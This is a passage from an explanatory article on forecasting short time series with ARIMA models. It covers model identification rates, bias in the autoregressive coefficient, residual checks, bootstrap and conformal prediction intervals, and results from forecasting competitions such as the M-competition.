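The procedures found a pattern in a fifth to a third of the series that had none. When the coefficient was 0.2, they usually chose white noise or the wrong one of the two simplest models. Results for mixed models varied widely. When the two coefficients were 0.8 and 0.7 in size, SCAN correctly identified 71% to 77% of the differenced ARMA(1,1) series, ESACF 61% to 69%, and MINIC only 22% to 26%. But Stadnytska also cites an experiment by David Dickey on 600 ARMA(1,1) series of length 50, in which SCAN found the right orders for 34%, ESACF for 11% and MINIC for 9%.

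In *Success rates of automated ARIMA fitting* (freerangestats.info, 2015), Peter Ellis tested R's auto.arima, which selects models by AICc, on simulated series, using the full search instead of the stepwise one. For AR(1) series with φ = 0.5, auto.arima selected an AR(1) model for 29% of series with 20 values, 35% with 40, and 41% with 10,240. These rates are a little too low because Ellis counted an AR(1) model with an estimated mean as wrong. Counting it as right would raise the overall rate from 35% to 41%.

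Ten thousand observations helped so little because the AIC penalty stays at 2 per coefficient however long the series is, as does the AICc penalty once n is large. An unneeded coefficient improves the fit by more than 2 by chance in about 16% of samples, and a full search tries many such coefficients. BIC avoids this problem on long series because its penalty grows with n.

Ellis also reported that the software never recovered an ARMA(3,3) model in 5,000 attempts. This result is uninformative because the full search in auto.arima allows at most five AR and MA terms in total by default, so it could not have returned a model with six.

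*Inadmissibility of the corrected Akaike information criterion* (2022) compares AIC with AICc at n = 20, but for ordinary regression, not time series. It reports results for 1,000 simulated data sets with ten nested candidate models, the fifth of which was true. AIC chose the true model 352 times, a larger one 507 times and a smaller one 141 times. AICc chose the true model 460 times, a larger one 63 times and a smaller one 477 times, so it replaced most of the overfitting with underfitting.

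Some published success rates are much higher, but they depend heavily on the list of candidate models. Giurcăneanu and Rissanen (2006), in *Estimation of AR and ARMA models by stochastic complexity*, found that BIC identified 93% of AR(1) series, 79% of AR(2) series and 52% of AR(3) series with only 25 values. But their series were strongly dependent, with AR(1) coefficients between 0.8 and 1 in absolute value, and the candidates ran from AR(1) to AR(6), with no white noise option. Always choosing AR(1) would have been correct for every AR(1) series.

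Even with a few hundred observations, the evidence for the right model can be modest. *Nested Sampling for ARIMA Model Selection in Astronomical Time-Series Analysis* (Naik and Handley, 2025) reports the probability of each candidate model for a simulated AR(2) series of 300 values. The AR(2) model was the most probable, at only about 30%.

### Estimating φ from 10 to 100 values

Krone and colleagues compared methods of estimating φ when the series is known to be AR(1). They simulated series of 10, 25, 40, 50 and 100 values, with φ from −0.9 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. They tested the sample autocorrelation r(1), least squares, maximum likelihood, and the C-statistic, which is r(1) plus a correction based on the first and last values. They also tested two Bayesian estimates, which combine the data with a prior distribution for φ. One prior was flat between −1 and 1, and the other, the symmetrized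 reference prior, gave more weight to values near those limits.

All the methods tended to pull the estimate towards zero, and the bias was larger for positive φ, broadly in line with the formulas in the previous section. With 25 or more values, the reference prior gave the smallest bias at every φ, and r(1) gave the largest for positive φ. However, r(1) varied less from sample to sample than the other estimates when φ was between −0.7 and 0.4, while the reference-prior estimate varied most when φ was between −0.6 and 0.6. For moderate autocorrelation, the reduction in bias is therefore not worth the extra variability to a forecaster who has only one series. The differences between methods nearly vanished at n = 100.

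Least squares has its own fault on very short series, where it can estimate φ to be beyond ±1. Such an estimate would make the forecasts diverge. This happened in 15.1% of series with 10 values and φ = 0.9, and in at most 2.3% of series with 25 to 50 values.

The tests of whether φ differs from zero had little power. With 25 values, most methods detected autocorrelation in 80% of series only when φ was at least 0.7. With 100 values, a φ of 0.3 was enough. With 10 values, no method reached 80% for any positive φ. A calculation for φ = 0.5 and n = 25 shows why. An estimate has to reach about 0.40 to be significant, and the bias of least squares lowers the average estimate to about 0.40, so the test misses roughly half of such series. Yet with 25 values, an AR(1) forecast is more accurate on average than a forecast from the mean once φ exceeds 0.2.

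In a second experiment, Krone and colleagues fitted AR(1) models to ARMA(1,1) series of 25 and 50 values, generated with φ and θ ranging from −0.9 to 0.9. The estimate of φ became more biased as θ moved away from zero. Autocorrelation was easier to detect when θ was positive and harder when it was negative. With maximum likelihood, the bias was usually larger for series of 50 values than for series of 25.

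For forecasting, though, this bias is useful. An AR(1) model fitted to data from another process estimates the lag-one autocorrelation, which is the best coefficient for a forecast that uses only the last value. Suppose φ and θ are both 0.45, which makes the lag-one autocorrelation 0.67. Using 0.67 in an AR(1) model gives a one-step mean squared error 10% above the shock variance, compared with 20% for using the true φ of 0.45 without the moving-average term. The true ARMA(1,1) model would do better than either if its coefficients were known, but estimating its extra coefficient from 25 values adds about 4%. The AR(1) model's mean squared error is therefore only about 6% higher than that of the ARMA(1,1) model.

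### What the residual check misses

The Box-Pierce and Ljung-Box tests check a model's residuals for signs that the model is wrong. Davies (1977), in *Model Misspecification in Time Series Analysis*, concluded that, with a few exceptions, the tests are "rather weak at detecting misspecified models".

Part of the difficulty is that fitting a model removes some of the evidence against it. Davies simulated 1,000 white-noise series of 50 values and fitted an AR(1) model to each. The lag-one autocorrelation of white noise has a standard deviation of about 0.14 at this length, but in the residuals the standard deviation was only 0.03, because the estimation had forced the autocorrelation almost to zero. A small residual autocorrelation at lag one is therefore almost no evidence that the model is right.

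The Ljung and Box experiment described earlier, which fitted AR(1) models to AR(2) series, also covered larger misfits. The table adds two of them, with approximate values for shorter series calculated from the noncentral chi-square distribution. At n = 100, this calculation comes within about three percentage points of the simulated figures. All figures are for ten lags. The last column shows how much the missing coefficient affects next-step forecasts when the other coefficients are known.

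| Missing second coefficient | Detected, n = 100 (simulated) | n = 50 (approx.) | n = 30 (approx.) | Increase in one-step MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.21 | 29% | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| −0.35 | 72% | 40% | 25% | 14% |
| −0.49 | 96% | 80% | 55% | 32% |

With thirty values, the test misses the smallest misfit nine times in ten, but this matters little, because omitting the coefficient raises the mean squared error by 5% and estimating it would still raise that error by about 3%. The misfit in the middle row is more serious, because it raises the error by 14% and the test misses it in three series out of four. Adding the second coefficient and testing it directly would detect that misfit about half the time.

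Using more lags in the Ljung-Box test does not help and also produces false alarms. Hyndman, in *Thoughts on the Ljung-Box test*, simulated 10,000 white-noise series at each of four lengths from 20 to 1,000. The test tended to reject more than the nominal 5% of them unless it used few lags.

### Finding the true model and forecasting well

Despite these failures, a wrong model can usually still forecast well if its misfit (−2 log L) is only slightly larger than the right model's. The expected gap in misfit between the two is about n times the proportional increase in the one-step mean squared error. If the wrong model's mean squared error is 5% higher and n is 40, the expected gap is only 2, less than its typical random variation of about 2.8. The data therefore fail to separate two models mainly when their one-step forecasts are about equally accurate.

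Two models give nearly the same forecasts when they put nearly the same weights on past values. An AR(1) model puts weight φ on the last deviation from the mean and none on earlier ones. An MA(1) model puts weights of θ, −θ², θ³ and so on. With θ = 0.2, these are 0.2, −0.04 and 0.008, so values before the last one hardly affect the forecast. The best AR(1) model for such a series has a mean squared error only 0.15% higher than that of the true model. Stadnytska's three procedures identified these series correctly at most 11% of the time, but choosing AR(1) instead would have made the forecasts only slightly less accurate.

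The success rate can also stay much the same while the harm from choosing a wrong model changes enormously. In Ellis's experiment, the most common wrong answer for AR(1) series was ARMA(3,2), which has four unneeded coefficients. At n = 20, these would add at least 20% of the shock variance to the mean squared error, and probably more, because the software tends to select them when chance has made them look useful. At n = 10,240, they would add about 0.04%. Yet the success rate rose only from 29% to 41% between those lengths. For ESACF, the success rate can even fall as the series gets longer. Stadnytska cites a drop from 58% at n = 50 to 13% at n = 1,000 for one ARMA(1,1) model, and notes that the larger models ESACF selected instead may behave much like the true one.

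Choosing the true model can even make forecasts worse, as it does on average when an AR(1) series has 25 values and φ is between −0.2 and 0.2. *Model Selection Techniques* (2018), a review, notes that with little data, the order that predicts best can depend on the sample size. Real series may have no true model. Davies reports the statistician Chris Chatfield's view that a fitted model is only a useful approximation to something far more complicated.

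The reply fails for some wrong models, however. Davies found that even long autoregressions can forecast some simple processes badly, such as a strong moving average, especially after allowing for estimation error. For an MA(1) series with θ = 0.9 and thirty values, the best autoregression had four terms, and its mean squared error was about 20% above that of an estimated MA(1) model. With θ = 0.63, the excess was only 7%.

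A mistake about differencing can also add little error one step ahead but much more at longer horizons. If the coefficients are known, treating an AR(1) series with φ = 0.9 as a random walk raises the one-step mean squared error by about 5%, and so does treating an MA(1) series with θ = 0.5 as AR(1). Far ahead, however, the random walk's mean squared error is twice that of the true model, whereas the AR(1) forecast of the MA(1) series soon returns to the mean, as it should. Counting correct identifications hides this difference because both mistakes count equally.

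## How far the prediction intervals can be trusted

On a short series, the standard 95% prediction interval contains the future value less than 95% of the time, even when the analyst has found the right model. One reason is that its formula treats the estimated coefficients as exact. *Prediction Intervals for ARIMA Models* (Snyder, Ord and Koehler, 1997) calls this the "plug-in" method.

### Why the interval is too narrow

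For twenty readings from an AR(1) series with φ = 0.7 and normal shocks, the table gives the approximate coverage of a nominal 95% interval, first with only one fault present and then with all three.

| Fault | Next reading | Far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Treating the mean and φ as exact | 93.8% | 92% |
| Using the normal multiplier with an estimated σ | 93.4% | 93% |
| Underestimating φ | 95.0% | 90% |
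| All three | 92% | about 85% |

Errors in estimating the mean and φ raise the variance of the next forecast error by 2/n, or 10% with twenty readings. In forecasts far ahead, the error in φ no longer matters, but the error in the mean still does. Twenty readings with this much autocorrelation give a poor estimate of the mean. The variance of the sample mean is about 24% of the variance of the series.

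The multiplier of 1.96 is right only if σ is known. With twenty readings and two estimated coefficients, a better multiplier is 2.10, from a t distribution with 18 degrees of freedom. Software that divides the sum of squared residuals by n instead of n − 2, as maximum likelihood does, underestimates σ by another 5% and lowers the combined coverage for the next reading to about 91%.

The bias in φ doesn't affect the interval for the next reading, whose width depends only on σ, but it narrows all the later ones. With a true φ of 0.7 and twenty readings, least squares gives an estimate of about 0.545 on average. At that estimate, the long-horizon standard deviation is 1.19σ instead of 1.40σ, which is 15% too small. A persistent series usually covers only part of its range in so few readings, so the forecaster sees less variation than the process will eventually produce.

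A fourth fault is that the analyst chose the model using the same twenty readings. Suppose the series is white noise and the analyst uses AICc to choose between the mean and an AR(1) model. This wrongly selects AR(1) for about one series in ten, where chance has made the coefficient look useful. In those series, the fitted coefficient cuts the residual variance by about 20% and raises the variance of the next forecast error by about as much. The interval covers roughly 88% of outcomes, compared with 93% for a forecaster who always uses the mean. Averaged over all series, the loss is only about half a percentage point, but searching over more values of p and q would increase it. Leaving out a real coefficient harms coverage less, because the unexplained variation stays in the residuals and widens the interval.

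To correct the first two faults by hand for the next reading, a forecaster can use the t multiplier, divide by n − 2, and multiply the width by √(1 + 2/n). In the worked example of thirty readings, this widens next week's interval from ±7.8 to ±8.8.

### The bootstrap, step by step

The bootstrap replaces the formula with simulation. Thombs and Schucany (1990), in *Bootstrap Prediction Intervals for Autoregression*, applied it to autoregressions of known order. They generated each artificial series backwards, so that it ended with the same values as the real one. Pascual, Romo and Ruiz (2004), in *Bootstrap Predictive Inference for ARIMA Processes*, dropped this requirement, which made the method simpler and extended it to models with MA terms. For the AR(1) model of the thirty weekly readings, their version works like this:

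1. Fit the model, which gives a mean of 50 and φ = 0.45. Compute the 29 residuals, subtract their average, and multiply them by √(29/28) to offset some of the shrinkage caused by fitting.
2. Build an artificial series of thirty readings from the fitted equation. For each week's shock, draw one of the residuals at random, putting it back afterwards.
3. Estimate the mean and φ again from the artificial series. Suppose they come out as 49.2 and 0.31.
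4. Forecast from the real last reading, 56, with these new estimates, and add a randomly drawn residual. If the draw is −3, next week's simulated value is 49.2 + 0.31 × 6.8 − 3 = 48.3. Continue from 48.3 for the week after.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a thousand times. For each week, cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the simulated values. The rest span the 95% interval.

The coefficients differ from run to run, so the spread of the simulated values includes the uncertainty about the coefficients. The interval also takes its shape from the residuals, so it can be lopsided if they are.

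The bootstrap has two weaknesses of its own on short series. First, it never draws a shock outside the range of the residuals, although a new shock has a 2/21 chance, or nearly 10%, of falling outside the range of twenty earlier ones. Second, it repeats the downward bias in the estimate of φ. With twenty readings and a true φ of 0.7, the artificial series come from a fitted model with φ near 0.545, and the estimates from those series average about 0.41.

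### Coverage in simulations

Pascual, Romo and Ruiz (1999), in *Effects of Parameter Estimation on Prediction Densities*, measured coverage on 1,000 series from an ARMA(1,1) process with φ = 0.7 and θ = −0.3. This process has a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.47, close to that of the worked example. Their 2004 experiments included an AR(2) process that is nearly non-stationary because its two components fade by only 5% and 20% per step. In the rows marked "mixed", nine shocks in ten came from a normal distribution centred on −1 and the rest from one centred on 9. The order of the model was known in every case.

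| Process and shocks | Nominal | Steps ahead | n | Standard | Thombs-Schucany | Pascual-Romo-Ruiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARMA(1,1), normal | 95% | 1 | 25 | 92.7 | – | 92.7 |
| ARMA(1,1), normal | 95% | 3 | 25 | 93.6 | – | 93.1 |
| ARMA(1,1), normal | 95% | 1 | 50 | 94.0 | – | 93.5 |
| AR(2), normal | 80% | 3 | 25 | 70.0 | 70.1 | 73.3 |
| AR(2), normal | 80% | 3 | 50 | 75.7 | 75.2 | 76.9 |
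| AR(2), mixed | 95% | 3 | 25 | 87.5 | 86.0 | 87.8 |
| AR(2), mixed | 95% | 3 | 50 | 91.0 | 89.5 | 91.1 |

For the moderately correlated process with normal shocks, the standard interval's coverage was only two percentage points below its target at n = 25, and the bootstrap was no better. The standard interval's average width one step ahead was 3.90, almost the same as the 3.92 that would be correct if the coefficients were known. Its coverage still fell short because the forecasts at its centre contained estimation error and its width varied from sample to sample.

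Coverage was much worse for the persistent process. At n = 25, the standard interval covered 70% instead of 80%, the Thombs-Schucany bootstrap did no better, and the newer bootstrap reached only 73%.

Pascual and colleagues also ran a bootstrap that skipped the re-estimation in step 3. For the ARMA(1,1) process one step ahead, its coverage was 90.7% at n = 25, two points below the full version. At n = 100 the difference was 0.4 points, so uncertainty about the coefficients matters mainly in small samples.

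Skewed shocks give the bootstrap a clearer advantage. With exponential shocks and 25 values, both intervals contained the one-step-ahead outcome about 93% of the time, but the bootstrap's misses were more evenly split between the two sides. The outcome fell below the bootstrap interval 2.8% of the time and above it 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.6% and 6.4% for the standard interval.

The same thing happened with a real series of 48 hormone readings. Pascual and colleagues fitted an AR(1) model to the first 40 and obtained φ = 0.48 and residuals with a long upper tail. The standard 80% intervals contained three of the remaining eight readings, while the bootstrap intervals contained five and were no wider. Re-estimating the coefficients made hardly any difference, so the gain came from allowing for the shape of the shocks' distribution. However, eight consecutive readings from one series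 are very little evidence.

One result in the 2004 paper is probably an error. For a process that needs two differences, the paper reports that the standard intervals three steps ahead are about 27 units wide at every sample size from 25 to 100. The formula gives a width of 19.7 with the true coefficients, and the estimated width should approach that as the sample grows. Pascual and colleagues blame the excess width on the standard method, but a mistake in computing the ψ weights would explain it better.

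### Correcting the bias, and redoing the choice of order

Since the ordinary bootstrap repeats the bias in φ, several researchers correct φ before they simulate. *Bootstrapping prediction intervals for autoregressive models* (Clements and Taylor, 2001) combines such a correction with an allowance for parameter uncertainty to improve the coverage of Box-Jenkins intervals. *Bootstrap-after-Bootstrap Prediction Intervals for Autoregressive Models* (Kim, 2001) uses one bootstrap to measure the bias and a second to build the interval.

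In the AR(1) example with twenty readings, the forecaster estimates φ as 0.545, generates artificial series with that φ, and finds that their estimates average about 0.413. The shortfall of 0.132 is an estimate of the bias, and adding it back gives 0.677, close to the true 0.7. The long-horizon standard deviation is then 3% too small instead of 15%. However, correcting an estimate above about 0.83 in the same way would push φ past 1, so the software has to cap the result, and the correction helps least for the most persistent series.

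In simulations with stationary, nearly non-stationary and random-walk series, Kim found that standard and ordinary bootstrap intervals were often far too narrow, especially near a unit root. The corrected intervals were "accurate and conservative" in nearly all cases. They were probably conservative partly because Kim used Bonferroni intervals, which are meant to contain several future values at once and tend to be wide.

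The bootstrap can also account for uncertainty in the choice of p and q if the software chooses them again for each artificial series. *Bootstrap prediction intervals for autoregressions* (1998) does this for autoregressions. Lu and Wang, in *Bootstrap Prediction Interval for ARMA Models with Unknown Orders*, extend the method to ARMA models and find that it improves coverage significantly, especially when the sample is small and the true order is low. *Bootstrap prediction intervals for autoregression using asymptotically mean-unbiased estimators* combines the method with a bias correction, and the benefit is again clearest in small samples.

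All these methods still generate the artificial series from a model fitted to the real one. If the analyst has mistaken a random walk for a stationary series, every artificial series will be stationary too. The simulated futures will stay near a fixed level, and running more repetitions will not reveal the error.

### Chatfield on model uncertainty

In *Prediction Intervals*, Chatfield (1998) says that the effect of estimating the coefficients is of order 1/n and probably smaller than the effects of outliers and of doubt about the model's structure. Estimation may matter with fewer than about 50 observations, especially for models with many coefficients at long horizons. Even so, Chatfield thought the plug-in formula, which treats the estimated coefficients as the true ones, was usually adequate given the other uncertainties.

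Analysts usually try several models and keep one that fits. They then usually calculate the uncertainty as if they had known the model from the start, which *Model uncertainty and forecast accuracy* (1996) calls theoretically incorrect. Forecast errors turn out larger than the chosen model's residuals, which are small partly because the analyst chose the model for having small residuals. *Calculating Interval Forecasts* (Chatfield, 1993) uses an example to show the "overriding importance" of specifying the model carefully.

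How much this matters depends on which part of the model is in doubt. In the worked example, uncertainty about the mean widens the interval for twenty weeks ahead by only about 4%. After inconclusive tests on thirty readings, an analyst could also reasonably give the AR(1) model an 80% chance and the random walk a 20% chance. Mixing the two forecast distributions in those proportions widens the twenty-week interval from 41–59 to about 32–80, but next week's interval only from 45–61 to 45–62. Chatfield recommended such mixtures, with Bayesian weights, as one remedy for intervals that are too narrow.

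In *Model uncertainty and the forecast accuracy of ARMA models*, Mazzeu, Ruiz and Veiga compare uncertainty about the coefficients, the lag order and the distribution of the shocks, and find that the distribution matters most at moderate sample sizes. This seems to contradict Chatfield, but they count only the choice of ARMA order as model uncertainty, whereas Chatfield also includes differencing and changes in the process, which usually matter more.

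A simulation in freerangestats.info's *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016) separates the effect of estimating a model's parameters from the effect of choosing its order. It used 10,000 series from an ARIMA(1,1,1) process, each with 90 values for fitting and ten for testing. When the software was given the correct order, the intervals covered only slightly less than the nominal 80% and 95%. When auto.arima chose the order, coverage was noticeably lower and fell further as the horizon grew. The article gives wrong choices of d as the suspected cause. These series needed differencing, so the loss would probably be smaller for a clearly stationary series, where the software has less reason to difference.

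With real data, the process itself may also change. In R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow*, Hyndman recalls finding that nominal 95% intervals from exponential smoothing models could cover only 71% to 87% of held-back values. Estimation error alone would cause a smaller shortfall on most stationary series.

### Intervals built from past errors

A forecaster who distrusts the formula can base the interval's width on the errors the method has made. Zaborowski, Lipiecki and colleagues tested whether this works better with in-sample or out-of-sample errors in *Probabilistic forecasting via post-processing prediction errors* (August 2026). In-sample errors are the residuals of the fitted model, while out-of-sample errors come from forecasts made before the outcome was known.

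The study used 14,407 monthly series from the M4 forecasting competition, each cut to 324 observations, and forecast the last twelve months at horizons of one to twelve months. Automatic ARIMA was one of three forecasting methods. To collect out-of-sample errors, the model was first fitted to 72 observations and then refitted every month. The study used four methods to turn these errors into forecast distributions. Historical simulation adds past errors to the point forecast. Conformal prediction uses the absolute size of those errors, which makes the interval symmetric. Quantile regression estimates each percentile of the outcome from the point forecast, and GARCH lets the variance of the errors change over time.

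The measure was the continuous ranked probability score, which compares the whole forecast distribution with the outcome and rewards distributions that are both narrow and well placed. For ARIMA, the improvements over the standard normal distribution were:

| Method | In-sample errors | Out-of-sample errors |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal prediction | 3.67% | 3.37% |
| Historical simulation | 3.52% | 3.15% |
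| Quantile regression | 4.53% | 3.91% |
| GARCH | 2.67% | 1.78% |

In-sample errors scored better in all four rows and took about a second per series to produce, compared with more than three minutes for the others. There were also 72 more of them, so the better scores don't prove that they are the better kind of error. The score doesn't measure coverage, so a gain of 4% could come from better-shaped intervals that still miss too often.

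Little of this applies to a series of twenty or thirty values. Fitting two coefficients makes the residuals smaller than actual forecast errors, by less than 1% at n = 312 but by about 10% at n = 20. Zaborowski and colleagues adjust for this by rescaling the errors with the model's estimate of the forecast variance. They use the same estimate to scale one-step errors to longer horizons, so on a short series the bias in φ would also affect their intervals. They chose long series because the out-of-sample methods need many errors, and they expect the benefits to shrink when fewer are available.

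The percentiles also become unreliable when there are few errors. The interval extends above and below the forecast by the 95th percentile of the absolute errors, calculated with a standard interpolation rule. If past and future errors are alike, it covers 94.6% of outcomes with 240 errors, 90.5% with 19 and 87% with ten. Historical simulation estimates the two tails separately, so its coverage with 19 errors would be about 86%.

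Conformal prediction in its strict form avoids this loss by using a slightly larger error. With k past errors ranked from smallest to largest, the 95% interval extends to the error at rank 0.95 × (k + 1), rounded up. The next error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the coverage is at least 95% on average, whatever the distribution of the shocks and even if the model is wrong. But the method needs at least 19 past errors, because with fewer the required rank exceeds k. With exactly 19, the interval extends to the largest one.

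Suppose the forecaster fits the first model to half the readings and collects one-step errors from the other half:

| Readings | Errors | Highest level available | Chance that an 80% interval really covers less than 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 91% | 15% |
| 30 | 15 | 94% | 13% |
| 50 | 25 | 96% | 9% |

Twenty readings are therefore too few for a 95% conformal interval, unless the forecaster begins with a model fitted to one reading. Fifty are enough, but the interval's width then depends entirely on the largest error. An 80% interval for the next reading is usable with about thirty readings or more. The guarantee is an average over many series, but the interval for a particular series can be quite inaccurate, as the last column shows.

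The guarantee also requires the errors to be exchangeable, meaning that they would be just as probable in any other order. One-step errors from an adequate model nearly meet this condition on a stationary series. Three-step errors do not, because neighbouring ones share shocks, so fifteen of them contain less information than fifteen independent errors. A jump in the level breaks the condition altogether. Errors from before the jump are then of little use for predicting the size of later ones, and the interval will be too narrow until enough new errors have accumulated.

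## Tests on real series

Simulated data come from the kind of model the software fits, but sales figures and economic statistics may not. Forecasters therefore also test methods by hiding the last part of a real series, forecasting it from the rest, and comparing the forecasts with the hidden values. Most of the series in the large tests had a trend, a seasonal pattern or both, so the results apply only indirectly to short series without a trend.

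### A disputed case study

In 1973 the statisticians Chris Chatfield and D. L. Prothero published a case study in which the Box-Jenkins method failed. An engineering firm had given them 77 months of sales, from January 1965 to May 1971, and wanted forecasts for the following year. Sales were rising and the seasonal swings grew with them, so Chatfield and Prothero took logarithms before differencing. They then identified and estimated a model, and it passed their checks. *Box-Jenkins seasonal forecasting* (Prothero, 1975) gives a reworked version of the analysis, with a forecast of 1,221 for November 1971 and approximate 95% limits of ±899. The forecast is 36% above the previous November's 895, although November sales had never risen by more than about 30% in a year.

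Three other models with the same differencing also showed no serious fault in the checks. One of them forecast 992 for the same month.

In the printed discussion, G. Tunnicliffe Wilson blamed the logarithms. Sales had grown roughly along a straight line, by about 5 a month from a start near 100. Percentage growth therefore fell from about 5% a month to much less, which makes the line bend on a logarithmic scale. The model gave considerable weight to the first year, when percentage growth was highest. Instead of taking logarithms, Wilson raised the sales to a power of 0.34, roughly a cube root. Prothero obtained a November forecast of 980 ± 393 with a transformation of this kind, which also cut the average error of six-month forecasts by about a third in a test on the last 17 months.

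Box and Jenkins replied in the same year. They too estimated a transformation from the data, though by a method that Prothero considers cruder than Wilson's. They also cited other case studies, including one by Thompson and Tiao, who had fitted ARIMA models to almost sixteen years of monthly totals of telephones installed and removed in Wisconsin. Thompson and Tiao's forecasts for the next 24 months were quite good.

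Lauritzen (1974), in *Note on a Case-Study in Box-Jenkins Seasonal Forecasting of Time Series*, found that a much simpler rule forecast the telephone data better than the ARIMA model did. The rule assumed that removals per weekday would be 5% higher than in the same month a year earlier. Averaging Lauritzen's monthly figures gives a typical error for removals of 4.7% with the rule and 7.4% with the ARIMA model. For installations, the errors were 5.7% and 7.1%, though both methods forecast installations partly from an ARIMA model of the ratio between the two series. The rule also had the advantage of using the number of weekdays in each month, which the ARIMA model did not.

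The problem with the logarithms would not arise in a series without a trend, because it comes from curving a straight trend line. The checks can fail to distinguish between models with different forecasts whether or not a series has a trend. But the AR(1) and MA(1) forecasts of the thirty weekly readings differed by little more than one unit, whereas those from the engineering firm's models differed by 229.

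### Early comparisons

Larger comparisons at first favoured Box-Jenkins, including two that Prothero summarises. In 1969 D. J. Reid compared several methods on about 100 economic series, each with at least 50 observations. Box-Jenkins generally had smaller squared errors than Holt-Winters, a form of exponential smoothing that also tracks a trend and seasonal factors. In 1974 Paul Newbold and Clive Granger compared Box-Jenkins with two automatic methods, Holt-Winters and stepwise autoregression (a regression on past values), on 106 series. Box-Jenkins generally did best, and its advantage was largest at short horizons. But on 80 monthly series it was only slightly better than a combination of the two automatic forecasts.

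These comparisons were not entirely even. Most of Reid's series were national or industry totals, which tend to be less erratic than a single firm's sales. Newbold and Granger also compared an analyst's forecasts with those from software that ran unattended. Chatfield re-analysed seven of their series and found that adjusting the Holt-Winters forecasts by hand often improved them. He argued that a fair comparison would allow judgement on both sides. But he had chosen series on which Box-Jenkins had done much better, so we can't infer from them how much its average lead would shrink in such a comparison.

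Prothero compared the two methods on five seasonal series, including the engineering sales with the improved transformation. The table gives the average size of the errors, in the units of each series. "Later" means six steps ahead, or four for the quarterly series.

| Series | Readings used for fitting | Box-Jenkins, 1 step | Holt-Winters, 1 step | Box-Jenkins, later | Holt-Winters, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
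| I | 39 | 25.5 | 20.9 | 24.9 | 17.9 |
| II | 60 | 73.3 | 73.5 | 110.3 | 111.4 |
| III | 72 | 11.3 | 10.3 | 14.0 | 11.8 |
| IV (quarterly) | 36 | 2,481 | 2,522 | 3,227 | 3,117 |
| Engineering sales | 60 | 50.9 | 44.9 | 77.3 | 52.3 |

Box-Jenkins never won by as much as 2%, and its losses were often much larger. Reid had drawn up a decision tree for choosing a method, partly on a hunch. By Prothero's reading, it favoured Box-Jenkins for these series above 50 observations and Holt-Winters below. The tree picked the method with the better one-step forecasts for only two of the five series. Each method won on one of the two series with fewer than 50 observations for fitting.

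Five series are too few for a general conclusion, as Prothero says, and a more experienced analyst might have found better models. Both short series were also seasonal, which meant estimating the seasonal pattern as well as everything else from fewer than forty readings. There is less to estimate in a series of the same length with no trend or seasonal pattern.

### The 1979 study and the M-competition

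The next large test was less favourable to Box-Jenkins. *Accuracy of Forecasting* (Makridakis and Hibon, 1979) compared methods on 111 series. Single exponential smoothing, which models no trend, had a lower average percentage error than Box-Jenkins overall and at most horizons. Even the naive forecast did somewhat better than Box-Jenkins. Both simple methods used seasonally adjusted data, and the seasonal pattern was restored in their forecasts.

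They presented the paper to the Royal Statistical Society, where the discussion was lively. *Commentary on the Makridakis Time Series Competition (M-Competition)* (Armstrong and Lusk, 1983) collects later comments that recall some of the objections. James Durbin found it counterintuitive that smoothing seasonally adjusted data worked so well, and suggested trying Box-Jenkins on adjusted data too. Warren Gilchrist pointed out that averaging over many series can hide a method's success on one type of series. Another weakness was that one person had run all the methods.

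The M-competition (M for Makridakis) addressed several of these points. Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues (1982), in *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods*, used 1,001 series and 24 methods, with experts running the methods they knew. The Box-Jenkins analysts, Andersen and Weiss, needed more than an hour per series, so they forecast only every ninth one, or 111 in all. Of these, 20 were yearly, 23 quarterly and 68 monthly. The mean absolute percentage errors on those 111 series were:

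| Steps ahead | Naive, seasonally adjusted | Single exponential smoothing, seasonally adjusted | Box-Jenkins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5 | 7.8 | 10.3 |
| 3 | 13.9 | 13.1 | 11.4 |
| 6 | 17.4 | 17.2 | 17.1 |
| 12 | 14.5 | 13.6 | 16.4 |
| 18 | 30.8 | 30.1 | 34.2 |
| Average, 1 to 18 | 17.8 | 16.8 | 18.0 |

The errors are smaller at twelve steps than at six because only the monthly series have forecasts that far ahead. Box-Jenkins did best three steps ahead but worst at one step and at the longest horizons. More than a hundred hours of expert work produced forecasts that were, on average, about as accurate as repeating the last seasonally adjusted value.

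The other methods' gains were also mostly modest. In one of the commentaries Armstrong and Lusk published, Robert McLaughlin compared fifteen methods on the 68 monthly series. The naive forecast, with no seasonal adjustment, had an average error of 20% over the first twelve months. The best method reduced this by 38%. Once McLaughlin adjusted the naive forecast for seasonality, only six of the fifteen beat it. Almost everything the methods had predicted was the seasonal pattern, which a non-seasonal series doesn't have.

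In another commentary, Newbold objected that forecasters in practice think about their data, whereas 22 of the 24 methods ran without human intervention. He also doubted that anyone had plotted the series first. He seems to be wrong about this for Box-Jenkins, since Makridakis and colleagues say that the hour spent on each series included looking at a graph.

Newbold's explanation for poor ARIMA forecasts is more useful. Exponential smoothing is itself an ARIMA model, so an analyst whose ARIMA forecasts are much less accurate must have chosen a worse model from the same family. When Newbold and Granger examined such cases in their own study, they often found that an outlier had led them to the wrong model. The portmanteau test rarely, if ever, indicated a problem, even though many of their model choices had been tenuous. This mistake is especially likely with a short series.

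In the same set of commentaries, Michael Geurts suggested several reasons why Newbold and Granger's results might have differed so much from those of the competitions. Newbold and Granger might have used an inferior version of exponential smoothing, or series that happened to suit ARIMA models. The analysts in the later studies might also have missed the best Box-Jenkins models. Chatfield's re-analysis gives some support to the first explanation. The dispute went on for years, and Pack (1990) challenged a 1986 study that had concluded that exponential smoothing was usually better.

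The M-competition results by type of data are harder to apply to a short trendless series because they conflict. On yearly data, Box-Jenkins did about as well as single exponential smoothing, which ignores trend. Makridakis and colleagues suspect that the Box-Jenkins forecasts extended trends too far. Sophisticated methods did relatively better on non-seasonal series than on seasonal ones. But simple methods did much better on data from individual firms, and the organisers believed that sophisticated methods help less as randomness increases. A firm's weekly count of help-desk calls is both non-seasonal and noisy, so both findings apply to it. The groups were also small, with only 33 firm-level series and 35 macroeconomic ones.

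### Which step caused the errors

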